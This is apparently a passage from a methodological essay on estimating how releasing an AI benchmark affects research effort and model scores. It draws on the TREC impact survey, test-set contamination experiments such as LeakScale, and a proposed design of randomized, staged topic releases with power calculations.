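| Papers a year | Before | After, if researchers switch tasks | After, if new researchers join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task with the new dataset | 100 | 150 | 150 |
| Similar tasks | 300 | 250 | 300 |
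| Total | 400 | 400 | 450 |

Subtracting the percentage change in papers on similar tasks gives an effect of 67 percentage points if researchers switch from those tasks and 50 points if new researchers join. The estimate is larger when researchers switch, even though the release then added no papers overall. Ochiai and Matsuo's estimates of how much deep learning increased publication may have this problem, because they compare neural-network papers with other papers, and anyone who switched to neural networks would add to one group and reduce the other. A study should therefore also report the total number of papers across all the tasks that researchers might have left.

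According to Communications of the ACM, some groups release datasets together with competitions, hoping to draw attention to their field. One example is the Open Catalyst Project, which uses machine learning to look for materials that can act as chemical catalysts. Supporters of safety benchmarks similarly hope to shift research effort towards safety. But people worried about a particular dangerous ability would consider it harmful to shift effort towards that ability, even if AI as a whole advanced no faster.

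Paper counts also give every paper the same weight, although a few contribute far more than the rest. Souza and colleagues left out 23 papers because their citation counts were too extreme to compare with the others. One of these, which introduced the widely used neural-network design ResNet, had 95,139 citations, about a fifth as many as the 28,393 papers in the sample combined. The median paper in the sample had two. A count would rank a release that led to hundreds of minor papers far above one that led only to ResNet.

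Extra work on a dominant benchmark may also go in an unhelpful direction. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes an argument that such a benchmark favours methods that already suit its peculiarities. The number of papers and the scores could then both rise while better methods get less attention. Researchers can check for this by testing the new methods on other datasets.

### Asking what would have happened without TREC

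Surveys can cover work that never appears in papers, including work inside companies. In 1992, NIST started the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a series of annual contests in finding relevant documents. Until then, the largest test collection in common use had about 12,000 documents. The first TREC provided about 750,000, along with shared queries and judgments of which documents were relevant.

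NIST commissioned the research institute RTI International to estimate what TREC had achieved. *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010) compared the actual history with one in which no programme like TREC existed. The researchers interviewed experts, ran a web survey and then held follow-up interviews with some respondents. They received 404 survey replies and analysed the 93 from people who said they worked for US organisations.

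To isolate progress in search software, the survey asked people to imagine searching the 1999 web on a 1999 computer with a 2009 search engine. Respondents estimated how much faster they would find what they needed and how much of the improvement was due to TREC. On average, they estimated a 215% improvement, which the report treats as cutting search time by about half, and credited TREC with 32% of it.

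That share implies a very large effect. If search improved at a steady pace and 32% of the improvement depended on TREC, ten years of progress would have taken about 14.7 years without it (10/0.68), so TREC would have brought the search engines of 2009 forward by nearly five years. If the true share was 10%, the gain would be about 13 months.

The 32% estimate is probably too high. Rowe and colleagues advertised the survey on TREC's mailing list and a wider one for the field. About 83% of the 93 respondents had attended a TREC workshop, and 75% had published papers using its test collections. Many had built part of their careers on TREC and might have wanted NIST to keep funding it. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was "somewhat biased" and call the estimates of improvement and TREC's share "highly subjective".

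Respondents also had to judge a decade of change from memory, and it is easier to remember a method they learned at TREC than to imagine what they would have found elsewhere. The survey asked about only one cause, TREC. Asking respondents to divide the improvement among TREC, companies' own data, other research and other sources would at least have made them account for the other 68%.

Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, praised TREC for reviving research on search, but said its influence on web search had been weaker since the early 2000s. By then, search companies were using much larger document collections than TREC offered. The 32% figure covers 1999 to 2009, so most of that decade falls in the period of weaker influence.

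In another part of the survey, organisations estimated what TREC had been worth to them through a bidding game, in which a proposed sum is raised or lowered according to each answer. The results imply benefits of $3.35 to $5.07 for every dollar spent. However, follow-up interviews showed that company respondents had typically estimated the cost of reaching the same quality on the same schedule without TREC. Many companies said they would have spent whatever that took. If so, TREC saved them money but did not bring their products out any sooner.

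Academics could not have paid for replacements, and most based their answers on the time they would have wasted with worse data and methods. Some interviewees, particularly at companies, said their research would have been impossible without TREC and they would probably have researched something else. TREC may therefore have sped up progress in search partly by drawing people away from other work.

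Rowe and colleagues also thought that another government agency might eventually have created something like TREC, although nobody was publicly discussing the idea in the early 1990s. Their comparison assumes that no agency would have done so, so it may overstate TREC's effect.

Interviews are more convincing when they trace a specific chain of events. Around 1994, the computer scientist Eric Brewer asked Varian for experts on search. Varian referred him to a colleague, who pointed him to a formula that William Cooper had published at TREC, and Brewer based the search engine Inktomi on it. Researchers can check parts of this account against dated papers and code, but they would still have to guess what Brewer would have used without Cooper's formula.

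### Applying these designs to current models

CIFAR-10 and TREC's collections gave researchers both material for building better systems and a way to test them. Koch and colleagues describe datasets in general as serving both purposes. A benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified has only 500 tasks, far too few to train a leading model from scratch, so its release probably matters more as a target than as a source of data. Releases that include thousands of training tasks are closer to CIFAR-10 and TREC.

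The people doing the work have also changed. In Souza and colleagues' sample, only 9.4% of papers had an author from a company. They note that a few large companies now have the data, computing power and researchers to shape the field, and that open sharing has declined. Public papers could therefore show no change even if those companies put hundreds of people on a new benchmark. The companies could also pay for their own tests if nobody published one, as the search firms said they would have done.

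Paper counts are harder to interpret now that AI helps to write papers. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) uses other subjects' archives and a method like synthetic control to estimate how many mathematics papers would have appeared in 2026 if the patterns of 2018 to 2025 had continued. The same method could estimate how many papers on a task would have appeared without a new benchmark. But if AI tools speed up writing on that task more than on the comparison tasks, the extra papers will look like an effect of the benchmark's release.

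*What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (Wang, 2026) found 14,767 papers that introduced or updated tests for language models between January 2022 and August 2026, or about 260 a month. This gives researchers many releases to study, but any rise in work on a task is likely to follow several of them.

Nobody seems to have measured how the release of a recent benchmark changed what researchers work on. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) comes close in method by comparing papers that introduced safety benchmarks for language models with other papers on the same subject. The benchmark papers' code tended to get more stars on GitHub, but the papers had no clear advantage in citations. Stars measure interest in the benchmark itself, and people can star a project without changing their own work.

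*Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) offers a better template, although it studied the release of a model rather than a benchmark. It followed the GitHub activity of about 6,400 people who worked on language models and 4,800 who did not, before and after Meta released LLaMA in February 2023. Activity rose among those who worked on language models relative to those who did not, but OpenAI released GPT-4 only weeks after LLaMA, and the paper warns against strong causal claims. A similar study of a benchmark could follow the same people across all their projects to distinguish extra work from work moved from elsewhere, though it would still miss private work at companies.

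## Experiments that control exposure, and planning a release as one

Papers, launch posts and surveys record choices that people made for their own reasons, so researchers who rely on them have to work out what else influenced those choices. An experiment avoids this problem by making the choice at random. Researchers can randomize which questions a model sees in training, and a benchmark builder can randomize which questions or topics to publish first.

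A builder can publish a random half of a benchmark's questions and hide the rest. Because the split is random, the two halves are about equally difficult. A better training method raises scores on both halves, so general progress cancels out when the builder compares them. The same models answer both halves on the same day, so neither an outside event nor the builder's choice of release date can explain a gap. Earlier designs need a separate correction for each of these problems, and each correction has its own assumptions. Here the main other explanation for a gap is chance, and the builder can calculate how large a gap chance would produce.

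Without random assignment, even a large sample can give an unreliable estimate. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* compared 69 models by whether they were released before or after a benchmark. On GSM8K, the estimated advantage of the exposed models was +1.724 in log-odds when all questions were weighted equally, but −0.777 when questions with more precise estimates were given more weight. The few unexposed models were old and weak, and the study had no exposed models of similar ability to compare them with.

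### LeakScale

Singh published the LeakScale experiment in September 2026. It uses 2,048 small programming tasks, half in the database language SQLite and half in Python. Each task lacks one value and offers four options for it. An invented registry determines which option is correct, and the task contains no clues to the answer. A model can know the answer only from training, and otherwise has a 25% chance of guessing it.

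Before testing any model, Singh ran each program with all four options on hidden data. Singh kept a task only if one option always gave the right output and each of the others failed at least a quarter of the checks.

Singh then divided the tasks in each language into two balanced halves and trained two adapters for each model. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that changes how a finished model behaves. Singh trained adapter A on the answers to one half of the tasks and adapter B on the answers to the other half. Each answer appeared 32 times in each of two formats, which gave 32,768 training examples per adapter. Both adapters were also trained on the same background material.

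Every task therefore serves as its own control. The effect of exposure is the score with the adapter that saw the answer minus the score with the adapter that didn't. Differences in difficulty cancel out, as does any general benefit of extra training. If adapter A were better than B overall, the estimate would rise on one half of the tasks and fall equally on the other.

The experiment covered two models, two languages, 1,024 tasks per language and three versions of each task. Singh tested each model with adapter A, with adapter B and with neither, with 16 attempts at each task version, for a total of 589,824 answers.

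| Model and language | Score without exposure | Score with exposure | Effect in points | Effect after rewording | Effect after restructuring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQLite | 24.83% | 28.05% | 3.22 | 3.21 | 3.28 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | 7.20 | 7.50 | 2.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQLite | 25.01% | 35.67% | 10.66 | 10.31 | 5.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | 4.26 | 4.09 | 4.51 |

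The 95% intervals for all 12 effects exclude zero. Restructuring a task meant renaming its tables, columns or data fields, and for SQLite also generating new data. The gain probably persisted because each task kept the code that linked it to its answer in the registry.

The gains are small given that the adapters were trained on each answer 64 times. The 10.66-point effect is what we would expect if a model had learned 14% of the answers and guessed the rest, and the 3.22-point effect corresponds to learning about 4%. The gains may be small partly because Singh used adapter scales of 0.28 to 0.44, which presumably weakened the adapters' influence. The experiment is therefore good evidence that exposure alone can raise a score, but a poor guide to how much a real leak would raise it.

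Real benchmarks also differ from LeakScale because a capable model can work out many of the answers, and seeing an answer adds nothing if the model would have got the question right anyway. But real questions can teach a model something useful, unlike LeakScale's arbitrary answers. Singh trained only one adapter per half for each model and language, so the margins of error don't include how much memorisation would vary between repeated training runs.

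LeakScale's most important limit for the policy dispute is that it measures only item exposure. Nobody in the experiment was competing on a leaderboard or chose to work on a new kind of task, and the same is true of the experiments below. Fine-tuning older models to recreate newer models' lead was closer to an experiment on task preparation, but the researchers also chose that training themselves.

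### How the effect grows with repetition

Other experiments vary how many times the questions appear in a model's training data. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, put between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set into pretraining data. They trained a separate model for each number of copies, at sizes from 34 million to 344 million parameters. Up to ten copies made little difference, but at about 100 copies scores jumped to near their maximum.

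The test set contains about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies contain about 140 million. That is about 2% of the largest model's training data and about 20% of the smallest model's. Ordinary copying on the web is unlikely to give a benchmark such a large share of a leading model's training data.

The models had memorised solutions without learning mathematics. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores were 0.04% or lower, even for models that had seen 316 copies of the originals. Raising the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, from 0 to 1 cut scores by a factor of up to 40 after heavy exposure but only about 2 after light exposure. A study that tested old and new models at different temperatures could therefore show a false exposure effect or hide a real one.

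Multiple-choice answers take fewer repetitions to learn than long solutions. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, divided questions from seven benchmarks into groups and repeated each group a different number of times in training. A model with 1.6 billion parameters correctly answered 52% of unseen questions, 68% of those it had seen four times and 82% of those it had seen 12 times. For a model with 124 million parameters, the gains over unseen questions were only 6 points after four repetitions and 15 after 12.

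Further training can erase these gains. Bordt and colleagues also inserted benchmark questions four times into the training data of OLMo-7B, which raised its scores by an average of 17 points. They then continued with ordinary data for 13% of the remaining training time, and 87% of the gain disappeared. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Hubble*, using test questions and other text that they randomly assigned to appear between 0 and 256 times. When this material appeared only in the first quarter of training, the model had not memorised it by the end. Exposure during fine-tuning, which comes last, therefore probably matters more than a few copies on web pages used early in pretraining.

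Developers could run such an experiment inside their own training. In *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) propose inserting some test questions a known number of times and using the model's behaviour on them to correct its score. Simple detection methods needed only about ten known examples for calibration. But when a question had appeared once, these methods distinguished it from an unseen one only 52% to 56% of the time, barely better than guessing. The proposal also depends on developers' cooperation.

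### When half the questions help with the other half

Comparing seen with unseen questions underestimates the effect if learning one question helps with others. This kind of learning was rare in the Hubble models. But Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found that it helped a lot with unseen questions when they fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo 3 on half of a benchmark, with worked solutions written by Claude Opus 4.5.

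| Benchmark | Score before | Half used in training | Other half | Related test, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 28.3%, 27.7% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 50.1%, 49.5% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.3%, 49.2% |

On MuSR, the model improved by about 21 points on questions it had never seen. If a builder had published the first half and kept the second secret, the gap between the halves would have been 0.6 points, and the builder could easily have concluded that publication did nothing. On MBPP, by contrast, most of the gain was specific to the questions used in training.

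The improvement on MuSR did not carry over to TrueDetective, a related test. This suggests that the model had learned to answer MuSR questions in particular, but the evidence is weak because the model scored near chance on TrueDetective throughout. The ZebraLogic result is also uncertain, since Olmo 3's original training data contained about half of that test.

A builder who wants to measure more than item exposure therefore needs a third group of questions, on topics that developers do not yet know the benchmark covers.

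### What to prepare before release

Suppose a builder wants to publish 1,000 questions on 12 topics. To make the release an experiment, the builder writes 2,000 questions and seals a random half in each topic, using the sealed questions for scoring but never publishing them. The builder then draws six topics to release immediately and holds back the other six for a year.

| | Six topics released now | Six topics released later |
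|---|---|---|
| Questions to publish | 500, public immediately | 500, secret for a year |
| Sealed questions | 500 | 500 |

Related questions should go into the same half. Bordt and colleagues found near-duplicates, or questions that gave away another question's answer, in all seven benchmarks they used. If a builder publishes one such question and seals its partner, the sealed half is partly exposed. Drawing questions separately within each difficulty level keeps the halves similar.

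Outsiders should be able to check that the draw was fair. *BulkPR-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents, orders its tasks with a public randomness beacon, a service that publishes unpredictable numbers. A builder could publish a digital fingerprint of the question list, then use the beacon's next number to split the questions. Anyone who later sees the list could repeat the draw and confirm that the builder did not put the easier questions in one half.

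Some builders already do part of this. In *NitiBench+*, Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) introduced a benchmark of 1,670 questions from Thai court decisions. They keep 500 for a leaderboard, spread evenly over 17 areas of law, and released a public set with the same structure. They also ran 13 open-weight models on the whole benchmark, so they could calculate the gap in scores between the two sets for models that predate the release. But they did not hold back any areas of law, so the design can't show whether announcing a topic speeds up progress on it.

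Before publishing any of the 2,000 questions, the builder should score as many older models as possible on all of them and save the result for each question. These scores give the trend before release and show whether the draw made one half easier by chance. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeated the experiment by Bordt and colleagues, suggests that systematic differences between its groups of questions distorted one of its results. Scores from before the release let the builder measure such a difference and subtract it.

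Comparison tests are still needed to detect effects that reach every topic. At least one should cover a similar ability in a different format, and older models should score well above chance on it, which Olmo 3 did not do on TrueDetective.

Finally, the builder should register the analysis by publishing a dated plan before seeing any results from new models. The plan should specify the main outcome, the scale, which models count, how long developers need to respond, and how to handle withdrawn models or faulty questions. Publishing the plan doesn't require revealing any questions. *EA-Graph* (2026), a study of coding agents, published its registered decisions but gives out its test material only on request. Each copy contains a different marker string, so a leak can be traced to whoever received that copy.

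### Releasing topics in random order

On release day, the builder publishes the questions for the first six topics and keeps the other six secret, including their names. Until the other six are released, scores on them show how fast models improve on topics that developers have not heard about. In the invented example used for fresh copies, researchers had to estimate the expected score without a release, 57.3%, from other benchmarks. Here they could measure the score without a release directly on the unreleased topics, as long as preparation for the released topics did not also raise scores on the unreleased ones.

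The number of topics matters because the builder draws whole topics rather than single questions. Releasing two of four topics allows only six possible draws, so even the most striking result would come up by chance one time in six. If half the topics are released, six topics allow 20 draws and 12 allow 924.

Choosing topics involves the same compromise as choosing comparison tests. Preparation for one topic carries over to similar ones, but using very different topics makes the result less precise. A benchmark released with only half its topics may also attract less attention, so the experiment may measure the effect of a weaker release than usual.

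Groups of builders could apply the same idea to whole benchmarks. A funder with 20 finished benchmarks, for example, could publish ten now, chosen at random, and the other ten a year later. Developers would be less likely to guess what was coming, and the results would apply to more than one benchmark. However, governments and researchers would have to wait a year for half of the benchmarks.

After the release, the builder scores each new model on every part, under the same conditions and as soon as possible. The builder should also log when each developer first reports a score, which helps show whether progress sped up among those that adopted the benchmark. A small part of the sealed questions should stay unused until the end of the study. If models do better on the sealed questions already in use than on this reserve, repeated testing may have leaked the ones in use. *BulkPR-Bench* treats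 any change to its tasks as a new version, and a builder should do the same. The builder should also check both halves for faults.

### How precise the results would be

For one model that scores near 60% on both the 500 public and the 500 sealed questions, the standard error of the gap is:

√(0.6 × 0.4/500 + 0.6 × 0.4/500) = 0.031, or 3.1 points

A study of one model would have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 8.7 points (2.8 × 3.1). It would detect a three-point gap, as in the fresh-copy example, only about one time in six. Detecting a gap that small reliably would take about 4,200 questions in each half.

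Running the model many times on the same questions does not solve this. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, count all of a model's answers to one question as a single observation. They also show that a test needs about four times as many questions if the share that has leaked falls by half.

Pooling models helps more, but the benefit is limited because they all answer the same questions. Suppose the errors in any two models' gaps have a correlation of 0.5, since models tend to get the same questions wrong. Averaging ten models then reduces the standard error from 3.1 points to 2.3, and no number of models could bring it below 2.2. Subtracting the average gap of ten older models, taken from the archived scores, lowers the standard error to about 1.0 point if the questions' relative difficulty stays the same.

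Extra models are much less useful if they come from the same few companies. Each company decides whether to filter out the public questions or train on them, and that decision affects all its models. Suppose the true exposure effect varies between companies with a standard deviation of 4 points. With three companies, this variation alone gives the average a standard error of 2.3 points (4/√3), whether they release three models or thirty. With ten independent companies, the standard error falls to 1.3. This error matters when predicting the response to the next benchmark, but not when estimating only what happened at those three companies. Companies that train on each other's outputs or copy each other's methods provide even less independent evidence.

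The comparison between released and unreleased topics has its own margin of error. Suppose that, without any release, one year's gain would vary between topics with a standard deviation of 0.3 in log-odds. With six topics in each group, the standard error of the difference is 0.17 (0.3 × √(1/6 + 1/6)). The smallest effect the study could reliably detect is then 0.48, or about 3.5 months of progress at 0.14 a month. Detecting an effect of 1.7 months, the size in the invented example, would take about 50 topics in total. One ordinary benchmark could therefore rule out a very large effect but not a modest one, so builders have good reason to combine their results.

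### Reading the results

In this table, "up" means scores rose faster than the archived trend and the comparison tests would predict, and "level" means they did not.

| Public questions, released topics | Sealed questions, released topics | Unreleased topics | What it would probably mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Level | Level | Item exposure: models learned the published questions but did not get better at the topics |
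| Up | Up equally | Level | Task preparation or better ability on the released topics, or learning from the public questions that carried over to the sealed ones |
| Up | Up, but less | Level | The gap between the halves reflects item exposure; the rise on sealed questions has the same possible causes as in the row above |
| Up | Up equally | Up equally | Faster general progress in this area, or a release effect that spread to every topic |
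| Up | Up | Down | Developers may have moved effort from the unreleased topics to the released ones, so comparing the two overstates the net gain |
| Level | Level | Level | No sign of an effect, although the study may have missed a small one |

If scores rise equally in both halves, the builder cannot tell whether models have become more capable or just better prepared. *LLM Olympiad* (2026), which argues for sealed exams, also points out this limit of private test sets. To distinguish these explanations, the builder would need to test the same models on different tasks that use the same ability, preferably real work.

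Releasing the remaining topics a year later provides a second test. If release caused the earlier rise, progress on these topics should also speed up once they are released. But after that, no unreleased topics are left for comparison, so the experiment can't measure effects that take longer than a year to appear, such as those that depend on a new base model.

Like comparison benchmarks, the experiment can't measure a release's effect on AI as a whole, because that effect would look like general progress. Choosing at random which whole benchmarks to release first doesn't help, because if a release attracts investment or leads to a better general training method, scores will also rise on the unreleased benchmarks.
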